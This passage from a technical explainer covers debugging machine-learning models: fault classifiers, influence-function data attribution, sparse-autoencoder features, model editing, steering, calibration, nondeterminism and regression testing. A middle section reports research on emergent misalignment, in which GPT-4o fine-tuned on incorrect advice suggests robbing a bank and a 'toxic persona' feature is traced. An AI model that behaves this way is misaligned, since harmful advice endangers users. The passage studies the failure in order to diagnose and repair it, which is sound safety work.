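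Jahan then shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program. This kept each program's mix of faults but removed any link between a run's measurements and its fault label. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels still scored 0.41 on six fault types, compared with 0.47 for one trained on the real labels and 0.17 for chance. Most of the original classifier's apparent skill on familiar programs therefore didn't depend on recognising faults.

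Fixed rules can't memorise programs in this way, but they didn't identify the faults either. AutoTrainer's rules reported a problem in 94% of the runs and DeepDiagnosis's in all of them, whatever the fault type.

### What carries over to new programs

Some measurements did help with a simpler task, detecting runs whose loss exceeds one million. The most useful was curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. If the loss along one direction is λw²/2, where w is the distance from the best value and λ is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 5, the distance halves at each step. With a curvature of 25, it grows by half at each step, and the loss grows without bound. In this simple case, the loss grows whenever λ exceeds 2/η, regardless of the program, which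 may be why curvature is informative on unfamiliar programs.

Jahan scored the classifier by how often it ranked a randomly chosen unstable run above a randomly chosen stable one. On unfamiliar programs, adding curvature to its inputs raised the score from 0.918 to 0.977 after one epoch, although the confidence intervals overlap. But 96% of the unstable runs had exploded during that first epoch, so the classifier was mostly detecting failures that had already happened. When the classifier was not given the loss, adding curvature raised the score from 0.850 to 0.896 after one epoch and made no real difference after five.

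A simple rule that stops runs with extremely high curvature raised no false alarms on unfamiliar programs, but it caught only 10 of 179 unstable runs. It caught 121 on the programs Jahan used to build the rule.

Recording more measurements can make diagnosis worse. Jahan also tried to detect runs whose accuracy on training and held-out data differed by at least 10 percentage points. Adding details of the optimiser and the layers' outputs raised the score from 0.899 to 0.971 on familiar programs, but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.782 on unfamiliar ones. The typical size of a layer's outputs varies between programs, so it helps a classifier recognise the program.

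### Small programs and large runs

Most of these results come from small networks. More than 40% of the models in DeepLocalize's benchmark have fewer than 1,000 weights, and the smallest has four. Kim and colleagues describe most of the real faults that researchers have collected as rather simplistic, which is one reason they added injected faults. The correct diagnosis of an injected fault is known, but the fault is usually a change to a single setting, whereas the real programs in the benchmark often had several faults at once.

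This is only weak evidence of how well the tools would diagnose the largest training runs, which can fail in ways the tools don't cover. For example, a repeated random seed spoiled Hugging Face's SmolLM3 run. DeepFD's five fault types don't include that mistake, and a rule that looks for infinite values or a stalled loss would probably have missed it too, because the loss looked normal. DeepFD also trains a program ten times to diagnose it, which is practical for a network that trains in minutes but not for one that takes months.

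## Can a bad behaviour be traced to training data or to parts of the model?

A trained model can do something nobody wants even when the code is correct and the loss falls as it should. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When they then asked the model for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. No line of code or hyperparameter explains that answer, but an engineer can ask which training examples, or which numbers inside the model, led to it.

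### Which examples caused this output?

Data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a given output. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate this effect without retraining.

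If training has reached a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. Removing one example, whose gradient is g_train, leaves the others with a total of −g_train, so the weights have to move until the slope is zero again. If the loss curves sharply, a small move is enough, and if it is nearly flat, the weights move a long way. The Hessian, H, is the table of these curvatures for every pair of weights. The weights therefore change by about H⁻¹g_train. Multiplying this by g_test, the gradient of the loss on the output in question, gives

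change in test loss ≈ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

Suppose a taxi charges 2 per kilometre and nothing else, and a developer fits the model fare = w × kilometres to four trips of 1, 1, 2 and 2 kilometres. Someone mistyped one fare as 9 instead of 4. With half the squared error as the loss, the best fit is w = 3, so the model predicts 9 for a 3-kilometre test trip that should cost 6. The test gradient is (9 − 6) × 3 = 9. The curvature is the sum of the squared training distances, 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10.

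| Trip removed | Its gradient | Predicted change in test loss | Actual change after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either 1 km trip, fare 2 | 1 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| 2 km trip, fare 4 | 4 | +3.6 | +8.0 |
| 2 km trip, fare typed as 9 | −6 | −5.4 | −4.5 |

Only the mistyped trip has a negative score, so removing it should help. The sizes of the scores are rough because each 2-kilometre trip supplies 40% of the curvature, so removing one changes H considerably. In a large dataset, one example usually makes much less difference.

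A developer can also look for bad labels before anything fails, by using each training example as its own test. This gives the mistyped trip a score of 3.6, against 1.6 for the correct 2-kilometre trip and 0.1 for the short ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) uses this "self-influence" score to find mislabelled handwritten digits.

### Testing attribution by retraining

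Large networks violate the assumptions behind the formula. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that developers rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, and that its loss is often flat or curves downward in some directions, which makes the inverse of H undefined or misleading. H is also too big to use directly, since it would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Practical methods therefore approximate H or, in the crudest cases, leave it out and just compare gradients.

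The usual test of a data attribution method is to retrain the model without each of many random subsets of the data, then correlate the resulting losses with the losses the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports a best score of 0.11 on a language model with 14 million weights, after a wide search over the method's settings.

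Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, did far better by avoiding the approximation. They give every training example a weight of 1 in the loss, then work backward through every step of training to compute the exact slope of the test loss with respect to each weight. When 1% of the data was removed, their method scored 0.96 on a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. On a fine-tuned language model, Gemma-2B, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. The scores fall when more of the data is removed, because the method uses a straight line to estimate a curved function.

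This accuracy depends on fixing the random seed, because no data attribution method can predict the changes a new seed causes. MAGIC therefore estimates how one specific model would have turned out. An engineer who removes the suspect data and retrains with another seed may get a different result.

Each output also needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, so tracing 100 bad answers would take as much as 300 to 500 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by tracing weighted combinations of outputs and estimating each output's scores from the results. The paper tests this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights, both much smaller than a commercial chatbot.

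A method that predicts the effect of removing random training examples may still not give its highest scores to the examples that caused a behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training one language model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection without the sentences that showed a certain property, such as the use of "himself" and "herself". They took test sentences that only the first model handled correctly and checked whether the ten training sentences scored as most influential had the property.

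For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the property, but for "himself" and "herself" at most 30% did. A standard keyword search scored 100% on those, because the word itself is the clue, but it did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tests. Many sentences counted as misses were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

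Facts were harder to trace. The model trained on Wikipedia got about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported well right. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got about 400 of the 660 right. The filter probably missed some sentences, but a model can also infer an answer from related facts or from how often a name occurs. In such cases, the answer may not trace back to a small number of training examples.

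### Looking inside the model

The other approach changes the model's internal values, called activations, while it runs. In activation patching, an engineer runs the model on two similar inputs, one it handles well and one it doesn't. Suppose a neural spam filter blocks the clinic's message but delivers it when "Parking is free" becomes "Parking is paid". The engineer copies one component's output from the "paid" run into the "free" run and lets the calculation finish. If the filter now delivers the message, that component carries at least part of the effect of the word "free". If two components each carry enough of the effect to block the message, patching either one alone still leaves it blocked, and the engineer may wrongly rule out both.

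Single activations are often hard to interpret, because a network can represent more concepts than it has activations in a layer. It does this by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to recover these directions. As *BLOCK-EM* (2026) explains, its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of strengths z, and its decoder uses them to rebuild h:

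h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature or latent. Training keeps the rebuilt values close to the originals while pushing most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at once. For example, the activations (3, 4) could come from a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5. Researchers name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They test the feature by steering, which means adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model generates text.

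The same features can help search training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used them on the data for the later training stages of Tulu 3, an open language model. The search revealed that maths questions in a certain format made the model add "I hope it is correct". *Concept Influence* (2026) combines the two approaches by replacing the test loss in data attribution with a measure of the behaviour.

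### Tracing bad advice to a toxic persona

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. Wang and colleagues extended this to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and personal finance, with about 6,000 questions for each. Models fine-tuned on incorrect answers became misaligned in every case, while those fine-tuned on correct answers did not.

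To find out what fine-tuning had changed, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the middle of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most. They steered the original model with each feature and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent. Subtracting the same features from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

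The strongest feature was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Several other features were linked to sarcasm. The researchers argue that GPT-4o had learned to imitate morally questionable characters from its original training text. Strengthening the feature lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data because such a character is likely to give bad car advice, but the character is also likely to recommend robbing a bank.

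Picking features by how much they rose could miss the ones that matter most, since a feature can change a lot without affecting the answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimate how much less likely a given answer would be if a feature returned to its usual strength:

effect on loss ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

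Here a is the activation vector for the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer. Suppose the feature has a strength of 3 on this prompt and 1 on average, and the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit of strength. Returning the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4, which makes the answer about a third less likely. The influence function makes the same kind of linear estimate for a training example.

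They applied it to 35 pairs of answers from the same model to the same prompts, with one misaligned and one acceptable answer in each pair. The 100 features whose estimated effect differed most between the answers included more features that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the 100 whose strength rose most. They repeated this with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. The same feature, linked to outrage and extreme political rhetoric, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%.

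### How much does the trace explain?

A feature that becomes stronger after fine-tuning is only correlated with the new behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on four open models and found that how much a feature strengthened did not predict the effect of steering with it. Of 126 features selected because their descriptions looked suspicious, only 25 could produce misalignment.

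Steering with a feature is evidence that it has a causal effect, provided that similar steering with other features doesn't produce the same result. On three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with random features that had shifted during fine-tuning. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also uses random controls. It identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which supports the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model.

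Steering shows what a feature can do, which may differ from what it did in the original failure. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with only 35% after the harmful fine-tuning. In two other models, suppressing the feature that caused the most misalignment did not reliably repair the fine-tuned versions. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice also weakened several features linked to a helpful assistant, and steering showed that these features affect behaviour too.

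Wang and colleagues don't claim to have a complete explanation, which would cover all of these features, how later layers use them, and how the training data created them. Different bad datasets led to different mixtures of misbehaviour, and none of the mixtures matched the effect of any single feature.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace the harmful features back to training data. The models' training text is secret, so they searched a million web pages from a public collection for those that most activated the features. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on cleaned-up versions of these pages made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. When a language model turned the same material into questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers, compared with 4.0% for questions and answers based on random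 pages. Both the subject matter and the format therefore contribute. Neither experiment shows that pages like these created the features. Testing that would require training a model from scratch without such pages.

### Five ways to repair the model

Once a developer has a suspect, there are several ways to act on it.

| Repair | Cost | What it changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the data and retrain | A full training run | Potentially every weight |
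| Fine-tune on good examples | A short training run | Many weights, or a small added set |
| Edit the weights | A short calculation for each fact or batch | Selected layers |
| Steer the activations | Finding a direction, then a little work on every request | One or more layers, while the model runs |
| Add an instruction | A few more words on every request | Only the input |

**Filtering** is the only one of these that removes the cause from the data, but a model trained on partly cleaned data can pass tests and still be affected. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared in tests once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect, but the activation of the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially at 5%. Filtering can also change unrelated answers. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences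 supporting facts, the model lost 261 facts but gained roughly 160 others. Removing "Warsaw", for example, could help the model choose Prague as the Czech capital. Some of these gains and losses may be chance, because the models trained with and without those sentences saw their data in different orders. Deleting the most influential examples may also achieve little. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched the effect of such changes, and tests rewriting the examples instead.

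Further fine-tuning quickly reduced emergent misalignment in a model that had been trained on insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, its misalignment score was 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the one trained on secure code.

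**Weight editing** is meant to make the narrowest change. Some methods use a form of activation patching to locate a fact in particular layers, then calculate new weights for those layers. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that such methods corrected only 38.5% of a model's wrong answers in realistic tests, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The earlier tests fed the model the correct words as it answered and cut off anything after the expected length. After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate fell to about 10%.

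Edits can also do damage that the usual tests don't detect. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to a model with 7 billion weights and then asked it about facts the edits hadn't touched. Each question came with a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. When the edits were made with a cautious form of fine-tuning, the model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at 62.75%, but its accuracy on the questions with documents fell from 59% to 47%. With MEMIT, which calculates new weights for five layers, accuracy fell to 45%. Applying the change to any one of those layers alone had almost no effect, so an engineer checking them one at a time would have missed the problem.

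In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tested, scores on the general knowledge test fell to chance, even though every edit still appeared successful. Which method fails seems to depend on the model and the edits. AlphaEdit was one of the three failures, but with MEMIT the same model stayed above chance. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which used 100 medical edits on other models, AlphaEdit preserved most abilities and MEMIT reduced scores on a maths test to zero. Newer methods may be safer. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that protects the directions in the weights that matter most for general ability, and report that it substantially preserves that ability through as many as 20,000 edits.

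**Steering** is easy to switch off, but it usually changes other behaviours too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three models while steering one behaviour at a time. On average, each intervention significantly changed between 22 and 33 of the others, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The effects between two behaviours were often asymmetric. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in these side effects. A method that estimates how a change spreads through later layers did better, correctly predicting whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. *Activation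 Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) finds that steering can also cause emergent misalignment, which OpenAI had used steering to study.

**Adding an instruction** is a surprisingly strong alternative. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods for making a model express a chosen concept in its answers. The table gives some of the results for Gemma 2 2B, with each quality scored from 0 to 2.

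| Method | Gain in the chosen concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR, steering with a learned direction | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

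Some steering methods had a stronger effect than the instruction, but those methods also had greater side effects overall. The results for fine-tuning the whole model come from fewer concepts, so they are less certain. These tests added a concept to the answers, and removing an unwanted behaviour may be harder. An instruction doesn't change the weights that produced the behaviour, so it works only while it is present and the model follows it.

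### Is interpretability the missing debugger?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is machine learning's closest equivalent to the tools that let a programmer pause a program and read its variables. Wang and colleagues found that with the autoencoder they quickly came up with ideas to test and made progress faster than with simpler methods. Some findings also have support from more than one team. Of the four features that Vetter and colleagues found could misalign a Llama model, other researchers had already identified three by a different method.

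Critics doubt that the features are good enough. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted by Stanford University, calls training sparse autoencoders more art than science and points out that they do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of steering. They also did poorly in the newer comparison by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, where neither of the two autoencoder methods improved the smaller model's combined score by even 0.1 points. But that comparison tests repair, and a feature that steers badly can still help an engineer find the cause.

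A programmer can read a variable's actual value, but a feature's name is an interpretation. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions behind OpenAI's "provocative" feature, and Vetter and colleagues call their selection of features subjective. The autoencoder also rebuilds the activations only approximately, so part of the cause may lie in what it leaves out. Fine-tuning on correct answers would have repaired the model just as well without anyone finding the toxic persona.

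Emergent misalignment was also a fairly easy case, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They knew what the bad behaviour was, another model could detect it, and they had copies of the model from before and after brief fine-tuning. To see whether the method could find a fault that nobody had noticed, they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that bring out the misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that stood out most. An engineer could guess from their descriptions which of the 100 features were dangerous, but would need some idea of what the bad behaviour is in order to measure it and test the guess by steering.

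## How can a test pass or fail when outputs are uncertain?

After any repair, an engineer needs a test to check whether it worked. In ordinary software, the usual test is an assertion, a line of code that runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Ko's faulty vowel program fails such a test on every run until someone changes the code.

Many models produce outputs that are hard to test with pass-or-fail assertions. A spam filter calculates the probability that a message is spam and blocks the message if that probability is above a threshold, such as 50%. An assertion that the filter delivers the clinic's message gives a repeatable result, but it passes at 49% and fails at 51%, and a failure may be one of the errors that even a good filter makes. A chatbot usually picks its words at random, so the same assertion can pass on one run and fail on the next.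 If a model answers each of 20 test questions correctly 95% of the time, all 20 assertions pass in only 36% of runs. The quality of a summary or a translation is a matter of degree, and different wordings can be equally good. An assertion that expects "Your appointment is on Monday" rejects "You're booked in for Monday", even though both are correct.

### When a wrong answer is evidence of a fault

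Suppose the filter gives a message an 80% chance of being spam, and the message turns out to be legitimate. Whether that error points to a fault depends on the filter's calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls a model calibrated if a fraction p of the predictions it makes with confidence p are correct. A calibrated filter therefore gets one in five of its 80% predictions wrong, so a single error at that confidence doesn't prove the filter is faulty. In ten such predictions, the chance of at least one error is 89%. Five or more errors in ten would be suspicious, because a calibrated filter makes that many only 3% of the time.

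To measure calibration, a developer sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. The table shows an example with 100 verdicts.

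| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 45 | 90% | 6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6, or 6 points. The filter is overconfident, mostly when its confidence is fairly high.

Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Temperature scaling divides the score z by a constant before the filter converts it into a probability. Dividing the clinic's score of 0.5 by 2 lowers the probability of spam from 62% to 56%. The score keeps its sign, so no verdict changes at a 50% threshold. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had been getting worse even as networks made fewer errors, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural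 Networks* (2021) reported that some recent image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

Calibrated probabilities also let a developer calculate the threshold. If blocking a legitimate message does nine times as much harm as delivering spam, the filter should block a message only when p, the probability that it is spam, is greater than 9(1 − p). This puts the threshold at 90%. By that standard, the clinic's message reveals a fault in the threshold, which is set in one line of ordinary code. The model's weights may be fine.

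A filter can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell good verdicts from bad ones. The filter in the table is right 78% of the time, so its ECE would be zero if it gave every verdict a confidence of 78%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also notes this weakness. The Brier score avoids it. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If every verdict has its bin's average confidence, the filter scores 0.161, while the constant 78% scores 0.172.

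ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. Guessing among the four options and always stating 25% earns a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the same as a model that is always certain and right 63% of the time. The paper emphasises that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 0.103. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure measure of calibration.

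Developers of language models rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The older GPT-4 report did include them, and showed that training on human feedback had made the model's calibration worse.

### The same question, different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities, and a pseudo-random number generator then picks the next token (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Before the conversion, the program divides the scores by a setting called the temperature. If the only two candidate tokens score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the program always takes the highest-scoring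 token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

Even with random sampling turned off, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. A common explanation was that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues, gave a different explanation in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI lab Thinking Machines. According to the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, running a language model usually involves no additions whose order varies in this way, and the main cause is the load on the server. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it splits up its sums. The rounding in one person's answer therefore depends on how many other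 people are using the service. A developer who resends a prompt that failed has not recreated the conditions of the failure, because those included the other requests in the batch.

Rounding changes a token only when two candidates have almost equal scores, but one changed token usually alters the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts through a model with 8 billion weights, first one at a time and then under load, generating 512 tokens per answer. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched to the end. After the first mismatch, most answers diverged almost immediately.

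The hardware and batch size used to run a model can change its test score. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 points with a common 16-bit number format, but almost zero with 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems.

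To fix this, He and colleagues proposed doing the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower because the processor can no longer divide the work in whichever way is fastest. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% in the original version and an average of 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. In 50 trials of one test, SGLang produced 18 different outputs in its normal mode and one in its deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

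Gond and colleagues found that one request for a deterministic answer slowed down every other request in the batch. With 11 requests running, total output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415. Their alternative generates text at full speed, then recalculates recent tokens in batches of a fixed size and goes back to correct any that differ. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need a deterministic answer skip the check.

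Even the deterministic modes don't always produce identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the scores for the next token, bit by bit, while varying the batch, the way the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier calculations. They tested four deterministic configurations of SGLang and its rival vLLM. Three of the four matched every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four showed mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also proved mathematically that its outputs don't depend on these variations, provided that certain components work correctly. A mismatch in the last bit seldom changes a word, though, and a deterministic system can still give the same wrong answer every time.

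To replay an AI agent's failure, a developer needs more than a repeatable model, because agents use tools such as web searches and databases. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a database from timing out. The developer also needs the exact text the model received and a recording of what each tool returned.

Repeatable output helps a developer find the cause of a failure, but the developer also needs tests to indicate what users will get. A fixed seed produces one of the many answers the model might give, and the same seed can produce a different answer after any change to the prompt or the weights. The developer therefore has to estimate how often the model is right.

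### How many cases a regression test needs

In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) gave a small language model the same 150 school math problems ten times at temperature 0.7, changing nothing between runs. Accuracy ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. A rule that treats any gap of 3 points as a regression would have raised a false alarm for 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs. At temperature zero, the scores from five runs differed by at most 0.67 points, the equivalent of one math problem.

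Suppose the old version of a model is right 90% of the time and the new one 88%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If each version answers its own random set of cases, the number of cases per version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The accuracies contribute 0.09 + 0.1056, the squared difference is 0.0004, and n comes to about 3,800.

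Much of this effort goes into averaging out the luck of which version got the harder cases. Giving both versions the same cases removes that luck. Suppose the new version gets 4% of the cases newly wrong and 2% newly right, for the same net drop of 2 points. Only these cases affect the difference, and the formula becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

where b is the share newly wrong and c the share newly right. This gives 7.84 × 0.0596 / 0.0004, or about 1,200 cases in total. A developer who wants to detect only a drop, and not an improvement, can replace 1.96 with 1.64 and manage with about 920.

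The variance in this formula comes from *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), which adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the two versions are equally good, each case on which they disagree is equally likely to favour either one. With 1,200 cases, the developer should see about 48 newly wrong and 24 newly right. Equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. When Kübler and colleagues compressed some of a model's internal calculations, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. By their test, the probability of a result at least that bad by chance was about 1 in 60,000. A test that treated the two scores as independent would not have detected the drop.

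They also recommend removing cases whose results are unlikely to change, and they cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the cases whose results did change. This saves computation, but it assumes that the next regression will affect the same kinds of cases as earlier changes did, so a fault that breaks easy questions could go unnoticed.

A developer can also ask each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from the random choice of answer, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly has only prediction noise, while one that always answers the same 70% of questions correctly has only data noise, so asking it again reveals nothing new. Wang found that prediction noise is usually the larger of the two for pairs of language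 models, so repeating questions greatly reduces the noise. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when the models solve about half of them.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Smallest statistically significant difference |
|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent | 11 points |
| Same problems compared one by one | 8 points |
| Same problems, with repeated answers averaged | 2–4 points |

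Arnob estimates that one run of 150 problems can reliably detect a change of 8.15 points, and five runs a change of 3.6. The detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, as expected when all the noise is prediction noise, which is the case when a model is compared with itself. Two versions that really differ will also differ in which questions they tend to get wrong, and repeating the questions won't reduce the noise from that difference. None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs with different seeds, which a developer has to measure separately when testing a training method.

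### A better average with newly broken cases

When a programmer changes ordinary code, a single test that used to pass and now fails is usually enough to stop the release. That rule would block almost every model update. If an update raises accuracy on a suite of 1,000 cases from 88% to 90% by fixing 60 cases and breaking 40, the suite has 40 new failures even though the new version is better. Those failures are not visible in the average, but a user who relied on one of those 40 answers will notice.

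*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these newly broken cases negative flips and measures them as a share of all cases, which is 4% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measures them as a share of the cases the old version got right, which gives 4.5%. It examined updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Of the HumanEval problems it examined, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of those. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates that brought only a small overall gain.

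Some flips are noise. If both versions have an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, the question will appear newly broken in 16% of single comparisons. Sheng and Lu used temperature zero, which removes the random choice of tokens, but a case where two answers were almost tied could still flip after a trivial change. To check whether a flip is noise, a developer can ask each version the question ten times. If the old version is right ten times and the new one twice, the flip reflects a real change.

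The developer should also read the broken cases, because a fault often affects one kind of input. Thirty failures about appointment dates suggest a specific cause, whereas forty scattered over every topic may be a side effect of a change that improved the model overall. The developer should confirm any such pattern on new cases, since testing 20 topics at the 5% level produces one false alarm on average, even if none has a real fault.

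Sheng and Lu tried to predict which cases an update would break, so that a service could send those cases to the old version. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, also comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often improved the predictions. No measure worked best for every update.

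### Testing without a known answer

All of these counts depend on someone being able to mark each answer right or wrong. When there is no test oracle, meaning no way to tell whether an answer is right, a developer can sometimes check how two outputs relate to each other, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. For example, a developer can test a sine program on an angle whose sine nobody knows by checking that sin(x) equals sin(180° − x).

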